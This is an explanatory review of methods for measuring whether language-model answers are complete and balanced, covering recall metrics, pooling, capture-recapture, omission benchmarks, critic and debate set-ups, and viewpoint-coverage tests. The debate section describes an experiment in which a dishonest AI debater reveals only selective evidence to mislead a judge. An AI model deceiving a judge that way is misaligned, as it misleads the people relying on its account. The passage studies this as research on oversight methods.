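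Dejl and colleagues also checked 50 outputs from each metric by hand. Direct prompting was fully correct in 88% of cases, the question-based metric in 66% and the entailment-based metric in 48%. The entailment-based metric often went wrong because it evaluated statements out of context. Direct prompting depended more on the choice of LLM than the question-based metric did. When the texts were long, it also sometimes failed to match statements of the same fact in different words.

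So an LLM that has the right documents can usually identify which of their facts an answer lacks, at least when the facts are few and contradict each other. This doesn't show that anyone can collect the right documents. In a more realistic trial, Dejl and colleagues took 500 questions from a Reddit forum, found three web pages for each through Google, and told five LLMs to write comprehensive answers from those pages. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.71 on the question-based metric and 0.83 on the direct-prompting metric. The first score is probably lower because the question-based metric divided the pages into more facts.

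Neither number measures the share of all the points that belonged in the answers. If the three pages for the savings question came from banks and didn't mention exit penalties, a reply that also left them out could score 1. Dejl and colleagues also warn that if the background texts contain misinformation, an answer will lose marks for leaving it out.

### Weighting the facts that a search finds

The formula above counts the bank's founding year as heavily as the exit penalty, provided both pass the relevance filter. Jafari and colleagues try to fix this in their importance-aware recall. The only input besides the question and the answer is a source to search, such as Wikipedia or Google. An LLM extracts facts from the retrieved documents, and a clustering step merges duplicates. An LLM judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and salience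 (how central it is to the topic). If those ratings are r and s,

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set how much each rating counts. The evaluator can keep the whole list or only its most important facts. Finally, the judge decides whether the answer covers each fact:

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

Here is how three facts about the savings account might score, with invented ratings and both α and β set to 1.

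| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving early incurs a penalty | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No |
| The rate won't change | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | Yes |
| The bank's founding year | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |

The reply covers two of the three facts, or 67%, but its weighted recall is 1.75/3.75, or 47%. NOHARM's severity weights work in much the same way, but are based on physicians' ratings. Jafari and colleagues do not report comparing the LLM's importance ratings with human judgements or having humans check the coverage decisions.

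Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several small open ones, on biographies and two sets of general questions. The models were better at covering the few most important facts than the full list. The researchers also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision, including GPT-4o-mini (42.6% recall, 38.6% precision).

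The biography results raise doubts about whether the reference lists are complete. GPT-4o-mini's precision was between 6% and 14%, while ChatGPT scored 58% in Min and colleagues' human check of biographies of the same people. GPT-4o-mini is newer and unlikely to be that much worse, so the retrieved passages probably lacked evidence for many true claims. The reference lists were drawn from the same passages, so they would lack those facts too.

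The instructions for extracting facts could cause further omissions, because the model is told to look for specific or unusual facts and "avoid general statements that apply to many things". Fixed-term accounts commonly have some penalty for early exit, so a model that followed this instruction closely might leave the penalty off the list. The judge would then have no chance to rate it, and weighting the listed facts could not correct the omission.

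### Merging what many systems find

Combining several sources should make a list more complete, and people who evaluate search engines have long relied on this. They can't read millions of documents to find every relevant one, so they use pooling. Many systems search the same collection, and the organisers merge the top results from each, often the first 100. Assessors judge every document in this pool, and the relevant ones become the reference list. The organisers treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

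Pooling is easier for assessors because they judge items instead of listing them. To apply it to answers, an evaluator can collect points from several models, a web search and a few human writers, remove duplicates, and ask an expert which ones belong. NOHARM's list of medical actions came from a pool of suggestions by eight LLMs.

A pool can't include what none of its contributors found. If all eight LLMs overlooked a necessary test, the test never reached NOHARM's physicians, and no system lost marks for omitting it. Pooling can also be unfair to a new system that didn't contribute, because a relevant document that only the new system finds is counted as a mistake.

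These gaps may not matter much for comparing systems. Justin Zobel found in a 1998 paper that TREC's pools reliably showed which systems were better, but overestimated recall because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pool. A developer choosing between two assistants could accept that error, but it would mislead a saver who wants to know whether one particular reply is complete, because the reply would seem more complete than it is.

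Variety among the contributors matters more than their number, because repeated attempts by one model can leave large gaps, as they did with Chen and colleagues' synonym lists.

### Estimating how many points are still missing

Pooling produces a longer list but doesn't show how many items are still missing. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake, and they estimate the number with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second batch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

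The same reasoning could apply to lists of points. If two independent lists contain n₁ and n₂ points and share m of them, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one model lists eight points about fixed-term accounts, another lists six, and four appear on both lists. The second model found four of the first model's eight points, or half. If it finds about half of everything, its six points are half of a total of 12. Together the lists contain 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different points, so about two are still missing. The formula doesn't identify those two, but an evaluator would know from it that the search isn't finished.

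With lists this short, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. If the lists share three points instead of four, the estimated total rises to 16. A judge could miss a shared point because the lists word it differently, as LLM judges often do with prose. Irrelevant points also distort the estimate, so someone has to remove them first. If each model adds one of its own, the estimate becomes 9 × 7 / 4, or nearly 16.

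A more serious weakness is that the method assumes the two lists are independent. Suppose both models were trained on similar web pages about savings accounts and tend to produce the same points. All six of the second model's points might then appear on the first model's list, giving an estimate of 8 × 6 / 6 = 8. The first list has eight points, so it seems complete, even if both lists leave out exit penalties.

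This can happen even when the models' lists differ. An answer might need 20 points, ten well known and ten obscure. If two models each name eight of the well-known points at random and none of the obscure ones, their lists will share 6.4 points on average. The estimated total is then 8 × 8 / 6.4 = 10, which matches the number of well-known points but leaves out the ten obscure ones.

Habits that the two models share generally lower the estimate, so it is safer to treat it as a rough minimum. An estimate well above the number of points already found is a reason to keep looking. If the estimate equals that number, the list may be complete, or both models may have missed the same points.

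### How much does a second model add?

The reliability of capture-recapture, or of a simple second opinion, depends on whether different models leave out the same things. There is little direct evidence on this, because most research on similarity between models is about creative writing.

The best-known claim comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argues that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Its main example is that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found that several kinds of analysis contradicted this. They also objected to the baseline, which compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more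 than either resembles a recipe. They still found some similarity in their own analysis, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse.

Even solid evidence that the models are similar wouldn't show whether their answers are complete. Two replies to the saver could match because both contain all six facts or because both omit the same two. To tell which, a researcher needs to compare the replies with something outside the models.

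In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) estimated completeness by comparing model responses with human ones. They collected thousands of human responses to three creative tasks and gave the same tasks to five open models, each at a low and a high temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). They converted every response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and counted a human response as covered if a model had produced something near it. For comparison, they measured how much a second, equally large group of human responses covered.

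| Task | Second human sample | Average of the ten model settings | Best single setting | Mix of all ten, same total number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.889 | 0.352 | 0.622 | 0.561 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.894 | 0.386 | 0.666 | 0.676 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.885 | 0.467 | 0.553 | 0.544 |

The mix covered more than the average setting on every task, but this is limited evidence for consulting several models because half of the settings used the low temperature, at which models covered much less. At the high temperature, the five models individually averaged 0.495, 0.552 and 0.534. Compared with those averages, mixing still helped with the rope and the unrelated words but added only 0.010 on fan fiction. It beat the best single setting on just one task, also by 0.010. When Yang and colleagues kept every response from all ten settings, the models had ten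 times as many attempts as the second human sample but still covered only 79% to 89% as much as that sample.

The models also tended to miss the same kinds of responses. On the rope task, the best setting covered 70% as much as the second human sample overall, but only 41% as much among the least typical 30% of responses. For the unrelated words, the figure dropped from 75% to 24%. In the invented example with 20 points, models likewise keep finding the common items and missing the unusual ones, so the overlap between their answers makes the total look too small.

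These numbers don't transfer directly to factual answers. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and leaving an unusual plot out of a Harry Potter story isn't a fault. Important facts may also be very common. For example, many web pages mention exit penalties, so a second model might well mention them.

*Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright et al., 2025) comes closer to the saver's problem because it counts distinct claims about the real world. Across 27 models and 155 topics, nearly all the models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Giving models retrieved documents widened the range. The extra claims may be trivial or wrong, so a wider range isn't necessarily more complete, but the results suggest that a search will often add more than another model would.

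A second model is most useful to the saver when its answer differs from the first. If it mentions an exit penalty that the first reply left out, and the penalty is in the bank's terms, the first reply was incomplete. If it repeats the same four claims, the saver has learned very little and would do better to read the terms, which the bank had to write whether or not anyone asked about penalties.

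## Can a language model find what another one left out?

An omission should be easiest to find when the complete text is available for comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to write out the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from the software-sharing site GitHub. A simple program that compares the two versions line by line would find every deleted line. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 of 71.2%, and none scored above 40% on the code changes.

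The researchers also gave three of the models the opposite task, finding lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems. All three scored about 99.5%. They scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding lines deleted from poems.

Fu and colleagues think the cause may be attention, the mechanism a language model uses to look up relevant parts of its input as it writes. Each piece of text has a "key" that the model uses to find it. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no key, so there is nothing to look up where the line used to be. To test this explanation, they put the words "missing line" in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

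This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where. That information would help a person checking a poem from memory too. The markers also can't fix the problem, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

The scores in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are out of date. The project's website ranks the same 14 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, and a current model that can run code could compare the two files directly. The contrast between finding added text and finding deleted text has held up better, and appears again in tests of newer models on harder material.

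*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gave judges worked solutions, each with a required step deleted, and asked whether the answer followed. The judges passed 78% to 99% of them, and the largest model passed 95.3%. The paper points out that passing such a solution is defensible if the remaining steps imply the missing one. Medical notes are a fairer test of whether a judge can find an omission, because nobody can work out a missing drug allergy from the rest of the note.

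### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues built such a test for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, released in August 2026. They build evaluation software at a company called Composo and designed one of the two methods they recommend, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and most of the judges' verdicts, so other researchers can check the work.

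The researchers needed pairs of notes that differ in exactly one respect. Clinicians' notes also leave out facts, so they couldn't serve as the complete versions. Instead, a model listed the facts in each consultation's transcript without seeing any note, and three more model calls checked the list for unsupported or trivial items. The researchers used the list to repair the consultation's note, then made a flawed copy of the repaired version. The copy lacks one fact in 298 of the 500 pairs and contains something added or altered in the other 202. The consultations were acted or scripted.

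Removing a single fact from a note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. They therefore kept three kinds of omission. Of the 293 omissions used in the main evaluation, 150 removed the fact completely, 86 left a fragment of it, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

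The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note worse, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The judge reads each note with the transcript before rating it. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, which combined three choices: whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note or also checks for missing information, whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times.

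The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where there is only one note and no perfect copy to compare it with. On single notes, the design that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

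The main judge was a GPT model that had to answer without reasoning. The researchers also ran two of the designs on a Gemini model whose reasoning can't be switched off. It scored about 0.95 on added or altered content, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. With one of those designs, it also flagged about 20% of single notes with an omission and fewer than 4% of complete ones. So models from more than one company have this weakness, but how bad it is depends on the model, and perhaps on whether it reasons first.

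### The remedies that failed

Telling a judge that gave a single yes-or-no answer to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. It flagged 40.3% of notes with an omission, up from 9.6%, and 31.8% of complete notes, up from 8.9%. Asking for a score instead of a yes-or-no answer reduced both correct flags and false alarms. Taking eight answers instead of one helped only slightly.

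Changing the judge's instructions worked a little better. Composo's production judge had an instruction saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting it did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The judge's paired score was still only 0.556.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. None of the gains held up on consultations GEPA had not seen. But the winning prompt from the first of three searches told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The judge couldn't follow that instruction properly because it had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers later let it reason before answering, the prompt became one of the two methods in the study that worked.

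### List the facts, then check each one

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. The remedy that helped was to replace that question with a series of specific ones, such as "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?", which a model can usually answer.

The researchers' version does this with a chain of separate model calls. One call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicated facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each one. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note and rechecks any that seem absent. The program flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The other version, a prompt that GEPA produced, lists and checks the facts in a single call with reasoning. It gives a score out of 10, and anything below 10 counts as a flag.

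| Method | Pairs ordered correctly, added or altered content | Pairs ordered correctly, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checks support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Chain of separate calls | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
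| Single call with GEPA's prompt | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

At these rates, if 300 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the single call would flag 111 of the 300 and raise 43 false alarms. The chain would flag 74 and raise 19 false alarms. Both do better on omissions graded critical, where the single call catches 58.9% and the chain 39.7%. The single call also costs about a tenth as much, but its output is only a number, so someone would have to reread the whole note to find the problem. The chain's output includes the missing fact and a quote from the transcript.

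The chain is worse at noticing added or altered content because a false statement doesn't remove anything from its list. Anyone using it would still need to check the individual claims.

Much of the improvement came from keeping a separate verdict on each fact. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.786. Averaging those verdicts into a coverage score loses much of this advantage, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage, while notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many incomplete notes as setting a threshold on the average.

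IatroBench contains an example of the same problem. Gringras had his main grader mark each critical action as present, partial or missing, and give a reason for any gaps. The grader labelled 329 responses as having addressed every critical action, but in 98 of them it had marked at least one action as missing in the same evaluation.

The chain of calls may do well on this benchmark because the researchers built the benchmark in much the same way, by listing facts from transcripts. Fox and colleagues answer that a simpler program with different prompts, which used a different model to extract the facts, ordered the pairs about as well. They also report that a physician agreed with the chain on all ten notes where its verdict differed from that of the best ordinary judge. The physician didn't know which method had given which verdict, but was a coauthor of the paper. The first reply is stronger,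 but it doesn't settle whether independent clinicians would regard leaving out those facts as a real failure of documentation, which nobody has tested.

The error rates also changed when the researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The chain flagged 22.4% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared, and the single call flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been right, because the earlier review set a very high bar for upholding omissions. After the researchers reset the single call's threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and flagged 5.2% of the cleared ones. So a buyer can't rely on a threshold copied from the benchmark. A rough automatic comparison of the wording found that when the chain flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified the omitted fact in 34 of 45 cases.

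Both methods usually miss the removal of a fact that is restated elsewhere in the note. Suppose the examination section no longer records a tender abdomen, but the doctor's assessment still mentions it. A model checking the note for that fact will find it in the assessment and not flag the omission. The chain flagged none of the 57 notes like this, and the single call flagged four. It is debatable whether these misses should count as failures, since the information is still in the note. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a clinician who consulted only the relevant section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but haven't tried it.

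### When there is no transcript

Both working methods start from a transcript, which contains everything the note could be expected to record. No single source contains everything a reply to the saver should cover. The bank's terms would include the exit penalty and the lock-in, but not the fact that the saver might do better to pay off a credit card first. For an open question like this, the judge has to make its own list of what belongs in the answer, and models are much worse at that than at checking a point someone gives them.

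In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model called OpenBioLLM whether chatbot answers to patients' questions were complete. The answers came from two collections, HealthBench and MedExpert. MedExpert has 540 answers in which clinicians had marked omissions and how much harm each could cause.

The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as less complete than a randomly chosen complete one. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. When given worked examples, the judges called more answers incomplete but were no better at telling which ones were.

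One method tested on MedExpert resembles the remedy for clinical notes. A model wrote a checklist for each question, using criteria from similar HealthBench questions as examples, and then checked the answer against it. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 with all three models. The comparison with Fox and colleagues is imperfect because the models were different and this method averaged its verdicts, which Fox and colleagues found to be a weak way to use them. But the missing source is probably part of the explanation, because checking items one by one doesn't help if the checklist leaves out the point that the clinician cared about.

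Agreement on the verdict could also be misleading. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified the same main gap in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in another 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In an example about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge objected that it didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure.

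I wouldn't conclude from this example that the judge was wrong, because pre-eclampsia seems a reasonable thing to mention and clinicians don't write down every possible omission. The exact percentages are uncertain, since GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under test, also decided whether the reasons matched, and the "clinician" verdicts on HealthBench came from GPT-4.1 applying physicians' criteria. Still, the study shows that a judge's verdict on an answer can match an expert's even when its reasons would lead a developer to quite different fixes.

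Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, had somewhat more success with mental-health chatbots. In one of their examples, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend, without mentioning a crisis line or emergency help. Ordinary LLM judges were right only 52% of the time on their counselling data. The researchers then had a model rate each response on 15 features, such as how much it hedged and how professional it sounded, and trained a classifier on the ratings. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.59 to 0.64 on omissions.

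The classifier may have learned that vague or generic responses tend to be incomplete, which would make it useful for deciding what a person should read first. But it couldn't identify what was missing, because none of its features is a list of what the response should have contained.

### Asking a rival to name the missing point

A critic is a model used to find faults in another model's answer. Suppose a critic reads the savings reply and writes, "This doesn't mention that the bank charges a penalty for leaving early." The saver can reread the reply to check whether it mentions a penalty, and read the bank's terms to check whether there is one. The saver still has to decide whether the penalty matters, but no longer has to think of the possibility alone.

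William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to criticise summaries that answered a question about a passage, and the criticisms could include relevant information that a summary had left out. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The criticisms also helped with summaries that human writers had deliberately made misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but there were signs that even they could detect problems that they didn't mention, which resembles the gap between judging a point and listing it.

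Debate gives the critic an incentive to search harder. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge, and rewarding whichever one the judge believes. In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The model arguing for Alaska objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought about the passport, but can easily judge whether it is a problem.

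Their experiment with images shows how debate can expose selective evidence. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The dishonest debater could choose to reveal only pixels that fitted the false digit, much as the savings reply gives mostly favourable facts, but the honest debater could respond with a pixel that didn't fit. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for six random pixels.

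Later tests have used text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after consulting one. That is encouraging, but the study tested how well people judged whether a claim was true, not how often the debaters brought up every important omission.

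Debating models also have no incentive to mention a fact that weakens both their cases. If one argues for the fixed-term account and the other for staying put, the second can strengthen its case by mentioning the exit penalty, but neither gains from mentioning the credit card, because paying it off would be better than both recommendations. An evaluator could avoid this by having the models debate whether the reply is complete, so that the critic wins by naming any serious omission.

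### Critics that share the gap, or invent one

A critic model with the same gaps as the first model may approve an incomplete reply, and in a debate between the two, neither will raise the missing point. Models often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure measures wrong answers rather than omissions, so it doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check.

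Using a different model as the critic is still better than using the same one twice. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Hangfan Zhang and colleagues studied a more cooperative kind of debate, in which several models discuss a problem and revise their answers. It often did no better than a single model that reasoned or made several attempts, but mixing different models improved the results. Giving the critic a document that the first model didn't use, such as the bank's terms, should help more.

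A critic can also make the opposite mistake of always finding something missing. Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing a list suggested additions even when nothing was missing. They conclude that more capable models are more willing to add items but no better at finding the ones that are missing. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for news previews that mislead by omission. Models that reasoned caught more of these previews but also raised more false alarms.

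Some invented gaps are easier to dismiss than others. The critic may flag the lock-in as missing when the reply mentions it, which the saver can see by rereading the reply. It may describe a fee that doesn't exist, which the saver can check in the bank's terms. Or it may raise something true that doesn't matter, and then the saver needs to know enough about savings to ignore it. That last kind seems to be common. When DeLucia and colleagues' judges called an answer incomplete and the clinician disagreed, the reason in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the method, was that the judge had flagged a gap that wasn't essential.

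This matters most when a program revises the answer automatically. If the program accepts every criticism, the answer will get longer with each revision and may never include the point an expert would have wanted. Setting a higher bar for what counts as a gap reduces unneeded additions but misses more real omissions. When Fox and colleagues had their chain of calls flag only critical missing facts, it caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission. When it flagged moderately important facts as well, it caught 59.0%, but it also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

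A critic's failure to find a gap is harder to interpret than a gap it names. Suppose half of all replies lack something important, and a critic matches the single-call method's results on the benchmark notes, catching 36.9% of the incomplete replies and wrongly flagging 6.2% of the rest. If it flags a reply, the chance that the reply is incomplete rises from 50% to about 86%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 40%. The single-call method had a transcript to work from, and a critic with only the saver's question and the reply would probably miss more, making its approval even weaker evidence that the reply is complete.

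## How is balance between viewpoints measured?

Counting the facts on each side is enough to show that the savings reply is unbalanced. Balance is harder to measure for a question such as whether a country should have stricter gun laws, because much of the disagreement is about values. A complete answer to that question has to include opinions, so the evaluator needs a way to decide which ones it should include.

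Researchers use "balance" for two things. I will call them viewpoint coverage, which is whether a single answer includes the range of reasonable views, and equal treatment, which is whether a model responds as well to a request from one side as to the matching request from the other. A model that writes equally good essays for and against gun control treats the sides equally, although neither essay covers both views.

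### Covering the range of reasonable views

The usual definition of viewpoint coverage comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They call the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A response has Overton pluralism if it includes every answer in the window.

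To score a response this way, an evaluator has to find out which views are in the window. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this by asking people. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. They recruited 1,208 participants who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote a short statement of their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other people, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective.

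A program then groups people who voted alike, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance what the viewpoints are. A group counts as represented if its members give the answer an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented").

coverage = groups represented / all groups

The OvertonScore is the average of this fraction over all the questions. A weighted version counts each group by its share of the participants.

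The gun control question produced six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini gave an answer that represented only two of them, the 61% who want stricter laws and a mixed group of about 5%. It therefore scored 2/6, or 0.33, and about 0.66 when groups are weighted by size. The other seven models' answers represented none of the six groups.

Across all 60 questions, the models' coverage averaged 0.39 after adjusting for question difficulty, ranging from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Coverage reaches only 0.69 even if a group counts as represented when any of the eight answers satisfied it. The weighted scores averaged 0.48. Only DeepSeek V3 had a weighted score above 0.52, which is what a model would get by satisfying just the largest group on every question.

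Participants rated how well an answer represented them, so a low score can reflect how the answer presented their view as well as whether it included it. Someone whose opinion gets one sentence followed by two objections may well give the answer a 3. These low scores therefore don't show that the answers left out most of the views.

The groups can also be very small. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions produced 9.6 groups on average. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented four of eight groups, for a coverage of 0.50. But those four groups contained only 6.8% of the participants, about four people, so the weighted score for the same answer is 0.07. Four people are not a significant swath of the population, so by Sorensen and colleagues' definition some of these views may not belong in the window.

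Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer evidence that the groups reflect real disagreement. Of the statements they voted on, participants agreed with 85% of those from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some difference was inevitable, though, because the program used these votes to form the groups.

The ranking depends on the questions. DeepSeek V3 scored lowest on the political questions and highest on the everyday ones, while o4-mini scored highest on the political questions and second to last on the everyday ones. In an earlier pilot with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked o4-mini first overall.

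They also built an automatic version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts each participant's rating of an answer from their written statement and their ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for simply averaging the participant's other ratings, so the model added little. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automatic and human scores, but that test used predicted ratings for one model at a time and human ratings for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mostly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh to first. The automatic version later gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, the lowest of 11 models. I wouldn't put much weight on those rankings.

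### Coverage and validity

OvertonBench has no direct penalty for including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that an evaluator should therefore report two numbers:

coverage = human-supported views in the answer / all human-supported views

validity = human-supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

These are recall and precision again, applied to viewpoints instead of facts. "Validity" here means that people support the view, whether or not it is true.

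Suppose a survey about cars in a town centre finds four views: ban them, ban them with exemptions for disabled drivers, ban them at weekends, and leave things as they are.

| Invented answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| A full ban, or no change | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| All four views | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| All four, plus four that nobody in the survey supports | 4/4 | 4/8 |
| A full ban, worded in three different ways | 1/4 | 1/1 |

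Coverage alone doesn't distinguish the second answer from the third. The last row holds only if the judge recognises the three wordings as one view. A judge who counted them separately would report coverage of 3/4, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend merging duplicates first.

Both numbers depend on who wrote the reference list, and an answer's validity drops if it suggests a popular idea that nobody in the survey mentioned.

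*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its reference views from free-form discussions instead of a survey. The method splits people's responses into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A model may therefore be able to present the other views but omit them when the user seems to have taken a side.

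Developers can also train models for coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way averaged a coverage score of 41.3, compared with 23.2 when it was only prompted to include several perspectives. Another model judges whether the answer expresses each view, and one comparison method scored 31.4 in one evaluation set-up and 60.3 in another. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods within a set-up, but they are a poor measure of how many views an answer covers.

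### Anthropic's paired prompts

Equal treatment is easier to test because nobody has to list the reasonable views. The evaluator writes two requests that differ only in which political side they favor and compares the responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The pairs include requests for a persuasive essay, a story, a joke, and the research that supports a position.

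Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both requests got similarly helpful responses, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly. The second is how often a response acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the third is how often the model refuses. The grader gives a probability for each measure, and the test's public code, Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, converts it to a yes or no at 0.5. A score of 95% means 95% of pairs passed, not that the average pair was 95% balanced.

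| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 acknowledged opposing perspectives less often than the other four models. Gemini still had the best score for even-handedness, even though it usually gave only the side it was asked for, because two equally one-sided essays can pass as a pair. A high even-handedness score is therefore very weak evidence that any single answer is balanced.

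The comparison between companies is also less direct than the table suggests. Anthropic ran Claude with its own app's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes guidance on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. It also notes that the test mainly covers US politics, looks at one response at a time, and gives every topic equal weight.

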